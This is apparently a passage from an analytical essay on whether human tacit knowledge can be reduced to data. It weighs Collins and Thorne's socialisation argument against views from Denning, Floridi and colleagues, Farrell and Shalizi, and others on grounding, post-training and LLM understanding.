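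"Closed" can also mean either that a field agrees on what counts as success or that it agrees on how to achieve it. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, as chess players agree on what counts as checkmate. But they had no agreed procedure for proving Sogge's conjecture, and the favoured ones had stalled short of the full result. Collins and Thorne define a field as hypernormal only when its procedures are settled and progress needs no creativity. Harmonic analysis doesn't meet that definition, so Collins now needs a broader exception than the earlier paper provided. Speed and endurance probably account for part of the machines' success, but even a fast search has to be directed towards useful approaches.

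The argument about new language is harder to assess. OpenAI's paper on the lower bound uses "sphere tensors" and assigns each tensor a "price", so the models can produce new technical terms. Collins could reply that anyone can define a term, but a community has to find it worth using. A human, Wang, named the coherent energy method. It would help to know whether mathematicians still talk about sphere tensors in five years.

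*LLMs can't jump*, a 2026 Google DeepMind position paper, describes a similar limit but gives a different reason for it. It argues that LLMs have mastered deduction and the discovery of patterns but cannot make the leap to a new principle that explains a surprising fact. It credits Einstein's leaps to thought experiments that grounded abstract symbols in physical sensation. Collins can't easily use this explanation, since he argued, against Dreyfus, that an individual can learn to understand a practice without the usual bodily experience.

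Robbins (2026) argues in *Universities Need to be Bolder* that LLMs are limited in choosing research questions. In Robbins's view, the mathematical problems were already there for LLMs to find, and models do badly when asked for a subject that nobody is investigating. When Robbins tried this, Claude Fable 5.2 suggested studying the fibres in centuries-old rag paper for evidence of trade routes, but the idea was not new. This was a single trial by one person, and many researchers would also struggle with the request.

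Together these objections suggest what would count against Collins. A model would have to pick out a question that nobody had posed, in a field where experts still disagreed about what the data were. It might go through the raw output of a new detector, propose that a disturbance everyone had treated as noise came from an unknown source, and describe that source in terms that physicists then adopted. The field would also have to be listed as open before the model began, because no discovery could refute critics who were free to call a field closed after a machine had succeeded in it.

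## Can human knowledge be reduced to data?

Cardiff Metropolitan University attributes to the June paper, *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge*, the claim that human knowledge "cannot be reduced to data alone", and Holistic News used it as a heading. The phrase does not appear in the paper's abstract. The nearest statement in Collins's own work is more cautious. In 2024, Collins wrote that socialisation depends on acquiring tacit knowledge and "cannot be straightforwardly replaced by bodies of information".

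### Three readings of the claim

The university's sentence could mean any of these:

- Present LLMs lack some of what people know.
- No model that learned only from text could know it.
- No data of any kind could convey it, even recordings of speech, sight and movement.

Most of Collins and Thorne's evidence is about present LLMs lacking some human knowledge, which hardly anyone disputes. They write that LLMs have no access to experts' conversations "as things stand".

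There is also reason to think that a text-only model would always lack something, because researchers talk about a new technique before they write it up. The model would soon catch up on each technique, but by then researchers would be discussing newer ones. Collins's thought experiment about a newborn with internet access suggests a more permanent limit, at least to readers who share his intuition that the baby would never form a stable picture of the world.

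Neither argument extends to all data. Collins thinks a machine that could understand speech and recognise objects might one day grow up in a family. Its microphone and camera would turn what it heard and saw into numbers, which are data in any ordinary sense. If the upbringing worked, the machine would have gained the knowledge from data. The university's sentence therefore fits the group's view only if "data alone" means data without the order and restrictions of an upbringing.

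### Denning and the representation problem

Peter Denning seems to hold that no data could be enough. His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, summarises his argument in *Turing's Mistake* (Denning, 2027). He argues that a computer can only work on data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form it can recognise. Tacit knowledge resists encoding, so a computer can't use it. Denning calls this the representation problem and applies it to common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture.

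His main historical example is Cyc, a database of common-sense facts begun by Doug Lenat, the researcher who put the case of Madeleine to Hubert Dreyfus. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, but these still did not give expert systems enough common sense to be experts. Cyc's entries were propositions, though, so its failure mainly shows the limits of propositions. If sensors on a violin bow recorded its position and pressure a thousand times a second, the recording would be data even if neither the violinist nor the engineer could state the rule behind the movements. A neural network might learn to reproduce those movements.

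Denning replies that a robot without a biological body could imitate the violinist and still not grasp how the music feels. That may be so, but this is a claim about feeling, and the robot could still acquire the skill. He also expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge, which people won't be able to read. He therefore concedes that a computer can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words. He thinks human tacit knowledge can't be put into a computer because we have no idea what to measure in our bodies to reveal it. That describes our present ignorance well, but it doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

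Collins and Denning agree that tacit knowledge is important but disagree about what a machine would need to acquire it. Denning thinks it would need a living body. Collins thinks an individual can acquire it with very little bodily experience, as Madeleine did, if a society provides the rest.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a less sweeping position held by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues. They distinguish whether a computation could describe human thought from whether anyone could recreate open-ended human thought by scaling up machine learning. The first could be possible even if the second is not. Knowledge might then be reducible to data in principle, but not by any method that developers could carry out.

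### An argument with four premises

Collins and Thorne do not set out their case formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Much of what people know is tacit and belongs to groups.
2. People acquire this knowledge through structured socialisation.
3. LLM training does not have that structure.
4. Nothing else yields the same knowledge.

The conclusion that LLMs lack much of what people know depends on the claim that LLMs can't acquire that knowledge in some other way. Similarly, people make vitamin D when sunlight falls on their skin, but someone who works nights and gets little sunlight may still have plenty of it because they take tablets.

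The laser builders and the physicists who ignored Clapham's paper are good evidence that much knowledge is tacit and shared. How much of it belongs to the group is less certain. Collins compares a person to a thermometer, which reads the temperature of the liquid it is dipped into. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give the individual a larger role. They point out that people can act on a changing world, revise their models as evidence comes in, and think of new goals. Without these abilities, culture would have nothing worth passing on. If they are right, some of what LLMs lack is a means of finding things out, and an LLM could get that from experiments without joining a group.

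(One of the four who wrote this article is James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. He is not Robert Evans of Cardiff, who co-wrote the June paper.)

Arithmetic gives the premise about structured socialisation some support. A child who hears 15,000 words a day hears about 55 million in ten years. Google reportedly used 3.6 trillion tokens for PaLM 2, some 65,000 times as many, so children clearly have some advantage besides quantity. Collins thinks the advantage is restriction, though he admits it goes against common sense that a narrower socialisation should be a better one. But children also have eyes and hands, and a brain that evolution shaped for learning language, and his evidence doesn't separate the effects of these advantages. His own case also suggests that the usual order of socialisation is not essential at every level, since he came close to the specialists' score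 on gravitational waves without an apprenticeship in physics.

### What text can carry

Tacit knowledge could also leave traces in text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an LLM's training text as the "linguistic traces" of bodily interaction and of practices governed by shared norms. Collins calls a similar idea implicit supervision. When a network learns English from unlabelled text, it finds a pattern that people put there by writing grammatically. Few of them could state the rules they were following, so the network has learned something tacit from a written record.

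*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) extends this to ethics. It describes LLMs as miniature versions of a whole society that have grasped morality "in concept" before any alignment, provided that their training text represents the society faithfully. The paper acknowledges that small communities with little written material will be poorly represented. Together, these points suggest that an LLM should be strongest on what nearly everyone in a society knows, because everyone writes with that knowledge, and weakest on what a few specialists say to one another. Collins expects LLMs to have trouble with both kinds of knowledge. The 20 chatbots that overlooked the value of a goat are a reason not to dismiss his view, since thinking of a goat's milk requires no specialist knowledge.

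Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that traces are not enough to solve the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. The problem is how symbols that a system handles by formal rules can come to be about things in the world. People connect the word "snow" to snow by seeing and touching it, by receiving reliable information that comes from it, and by belonging to a community whose members can ask one another for reasons.

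Floridi and his co-authors represent a person's experience as an arrow directly from the person to the world. The LLM's route has no such arrow and instead goes from a prompt through tokens to an output, which a human reader then interprets as being about something in the world, such as snow. In their view, the model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, which is different from learning that it is. LLMs get around the grounding problem by using text that people have already connected to the world, and they make mistakes where the patterns in that text don't apply.

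If this test required direct experience, a lot of human knowledge would fail it. Nobody has seen a gravitational wave, and most people who know that Paris is the capital of France learned it from someone else. Floridi and colleagues allow for this because the reader belongs to a community that maintains the connection between the name and the city. But the LLM's corpus comes from the same community. The reader has at least seen other cities, which must help, though blind people talk convincingly about colour without having seen any. The clearest difference between the reader and the LLM is that other people can ask the reader to justify a claim and hold the reader responsible for it. This difference is social, which brings the grounding argument close to Collins's.

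Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny that meaning requires contact with the world. They hold that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and that an LLM can learn many of those relations. For example, part of the meaning of "aunt" is its relation to "mother" and "sister". Floridi and colleagues answer that in people these relations rest on experience and social practice. That is probably true of people, but the dispute is about whether meaning always needs such a basis.

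### Post-training as an upbringing

The premise that LLM training has no structure suits the first stage best, though even there developers filter the text and favour some sources. Post-training adds more structure. Some of the people Collins sees as stand-in parents worked for a firm in Kenya. According to a *Time* report that Collins cites, OpenAI sent the firm tens of thousands of passages, and its workers labelled the toxic ones. Collins infers that the categories they used are common to Kenya and Western countries, and that people therefore learn them early in life. Some results of real primary socialisation thus reached the model through the workers' labels.

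Collins accepts that people also learn from being corrected, but he thinks a child already has a sense of truth and consistency to support the corrections, whereas an LLM has only the corrections. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* argues instead that the model already contains many moral systems before alignment, which "chisels away" at them until mainly the aligners' own values are left. Post-training would then be less like teaching a child morality than like telling a well-read adult which morality to follow. One could compare the two accounts by giving a model stories about broken promises before post-training and checking whether the characters in its continuations react as people would.

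Anthropic's training of Claude is closer to an upbringing than the examples Collins discusses. In January 2026 the company published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses in that training. The constitution replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic explains, for example, that Claude should give general priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

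Parents also explain their rules, because a child who knows that hot things burn may avoid the iron as well as the stove. The constitution also has the consistency that Collins says a family provides, because it gives one account of how to behave where the internet gives thousands. However, the model learns from this account only after it has learned from all the others, which is the reverse of the order in which a child learns.

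Floridi and colleagues have a different objection to treating post-training as a social practice. The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues that LLMs take part in norm-governed language through such training. Floridi and colleagues reply that a reward signal is not a reason to the model, which cannot consider whether to accept it and is not responsible for what it produces. A constitution partly answers this objection by putting the reasons into words. The model still cannot choose whether training on them changes its weights, but a two-year-old also has little say in how it is raised.

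Developers could test whether the explanations work as reasons. They could train one copy of a model on the rules alone and another on the rules with explanations, then compare the two on cases that only the explanations cover. If the second copy did no better, the training would resemble an upbringing only superficially.

### The same ability by another route

Dreyfus's mistake about chess is a problem for the premise that nothing else yields the same knowledge. Dreyfus believed that grandmasters see the board as a whole, in a way they can't fully explain, while a computer can only calculate moves and replies. The number of possible continuations grows so fast that calculation seemed hopeless. But according to Collins, a computer needed to look only a little further ahead to beat nearly everyone. It could win without the grandmasters' tacit knowledge.

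A defender of the premise could say that the computer had the ability without the knowledge. But if knowledge counts as human only when someone acquired it in the human way, the premise is true by definition and can't be used to predict what a machine can do. Collins more usefully asks whether a machine can be a "social prosthesis", meaning that it could take a person's place in society without anyone noticing. An LLM that learned differently from humans could pass this test, although Collins doubts that any will without being capable of socialisation.

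Collins and Thorne distinguish two kinds of action to explain why machines can already replace people in some tasks. A salute is mimeomorphic, meaning that anyone who repeats the movement repeats the action. A greeting is polimorphic, because the right words and gestures depend on the situation. People performing mimeomorphic actions are trying to behave like mechanisms without socialisation, so it's no surprise that real mechanisms can do the same.

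This narrows the premise to polimorphic actions, and even there it has exceptions. A good reply to a struggling pupil depends on the pupil, yet GPT-4o derived usable steps for such replies from written exchanges. Finding a proof of the local smoothing conjecture also had little in common with a fixed action such as a salute. The premise is more plausible for judgements that depend on knowing particular people, such as how seriously to take a strange argument from one physicist rather than another. This would be hard for a model to learn without contact with the group, because physicists seldom write down what they think of one another.

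### Learning from speech and action

Collins and Thorne suggest that LLMs could acquire more tacit knowledge through speech, writing that "the potential is there". An LLM that listened to gravitational wave physicists would still lack a general training in physics, which Collins also lacked. Collins and Thorne think the order of exposure matters as much as the medium.

Collins and Thorne also call the development dangerous, because they think nobody could check or correct all the speech if it came in continually from everywhere. Scientists control what enters their discussions by limiting who takes part. Developers can't rely on such groups, so they restrict what a model learns and correct its behaviour afterwards.

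The warning applies much more to unrestricted listening than to structured listening. The boundary a laboratory already maintains would protect a model that heard only that laboratory's meetings. The model's developers would mainly need the physicists' permission. The concession therefore matters more than the warning to the argument about data, since recordings of those meetings would also be data.

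Models can also learn from action. Floridi and colleagues mention Carta and colleagues (2023), who trained LLMs in interactive environments that gave them feedback on their actions. Such systems connect language and action better, at least in limited settings. Floridi and colleagues also discuss an experiment on whether models can connect words with scenes, by Wu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the car wash benchmark.

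The experiment measured surprisal, the same negative logarithm used as the penalty in training. In a hypothetical example, a picture of a horse raises the probability of "horse" from 0.02 to 0.20, and surprisal falls from 3.9 to 1.6. Wu and colleagues found that matching scenes or captions lowered surprisal by more than word co-occurrence would predict. They also traced the effect to particular attention heads and found that disabling some of those heads raised surprisal.

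Floridi and colleagues consider this only a more elaborate way around the grounding problem. A digital picture is itself a representation, so the model has linked one representation to another, not to the horse itself. But the human eye also turns light into nerve signals, and the brain has only those signals. Floridi and colleagues reply that human perception is richer and that people experience what they see. The difference in richness is one of degree, and better sensors could reduce it. The appeal to experience raises the question of consciousness, which Collins deliberately keeps out of his argument. Floridi and colleagues themselves say that philosophers still dispute whether a sufficiently advanced connection to the world could one day count as grounding.

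### Libraries or minds

Farrell and colleagues think it is a mistake to judge LLMs as possible members of society at all. They regard large models as a cultural and social technology, like print, markets and bureaucracies, that lets people use information other people have gathered. They use market prices to explain how this works. If drought ruins the wheat harvest, the price of flour goes up and a baker uses less of it, perhaps without hearing about the drought. Nobody would ask whether the price understands droughts, but through it the baker gets some of the farmers' knowledge in compressed form.

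Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) compares LLMs to a library's card catalogue, which also puts readers in touch with other minds. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) add that someone with access to a model and its corpus can trace an output to individual texts and the people who wrote them.

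This view agrees with Collins that the knowledge comes from people, but it doesn't depend on his theory of childhood. It also leaves open the possibility that data could be enough. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not someday seek the truth for itself, since human brains do. The comparison with a catalogue explains why a chatbot can mix real and imaginary book titles, but it fits recent mathematics badly. Shalizi wrote in April 2025 that LLMs are not reasoning systems. A catalogue could have led a mathematician to the papers that OpenAI's proof of local smoothing built on, but it could not have combined their ideas into a proof.

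*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) defends the idea that LLMs may understand. It accepts that there are good reasons for scepticism, but argues that many strong denials rest on misconceptions about people and AI. It disputes the argument that predicting the next token is too simple a goal to produce anything as complex as cognition. A simple goal can have complicated results. Natural selection, for example, favours only reproduction, but it has produced humans, who can do algebra.

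*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position. It credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited areas because they can reason in several steps and apply patterns systematically to new cases. But it says they lack a body, learning that continues during use, and the stable internal state that human-like understanding would need. The lack of continued learning is closest to Collins's concern, since a person who stops talking to a group gradually loses touch with what its members know.

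Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* and answer yes. The four come from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, and they think the conclusion is straightforward once people make fair comparisons, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they rank the evidence in tiers, from ordinary conversation through expert work to revolutionary discoveries, and think leading LLMs already meet the first two.

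According to one line in the article, which became the title of a blog post about it, all intelligence, human or artificial, has to extract structure from correlations. This directly challenges the claim about data, because it implies that human knowledge came from data in the first place, through the senses. But people also intervene in the world. A barometer falls before a storm, and someone who only had records of the two might wonder whether the barometer caused the storm. They could settle it by pushing the needle down by hand. LLMs can read about many such experiments, and agents can run some of their own, so this difference between people and LLMs is real but shrinking.

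Collins could accept that LLMs are generally intelligent and keep most of his theory. A brilliant visitor from another country might reason better than anyone in a physics department and still not know which journals the physicists there ignore or whose odd suggestions they take seriously.
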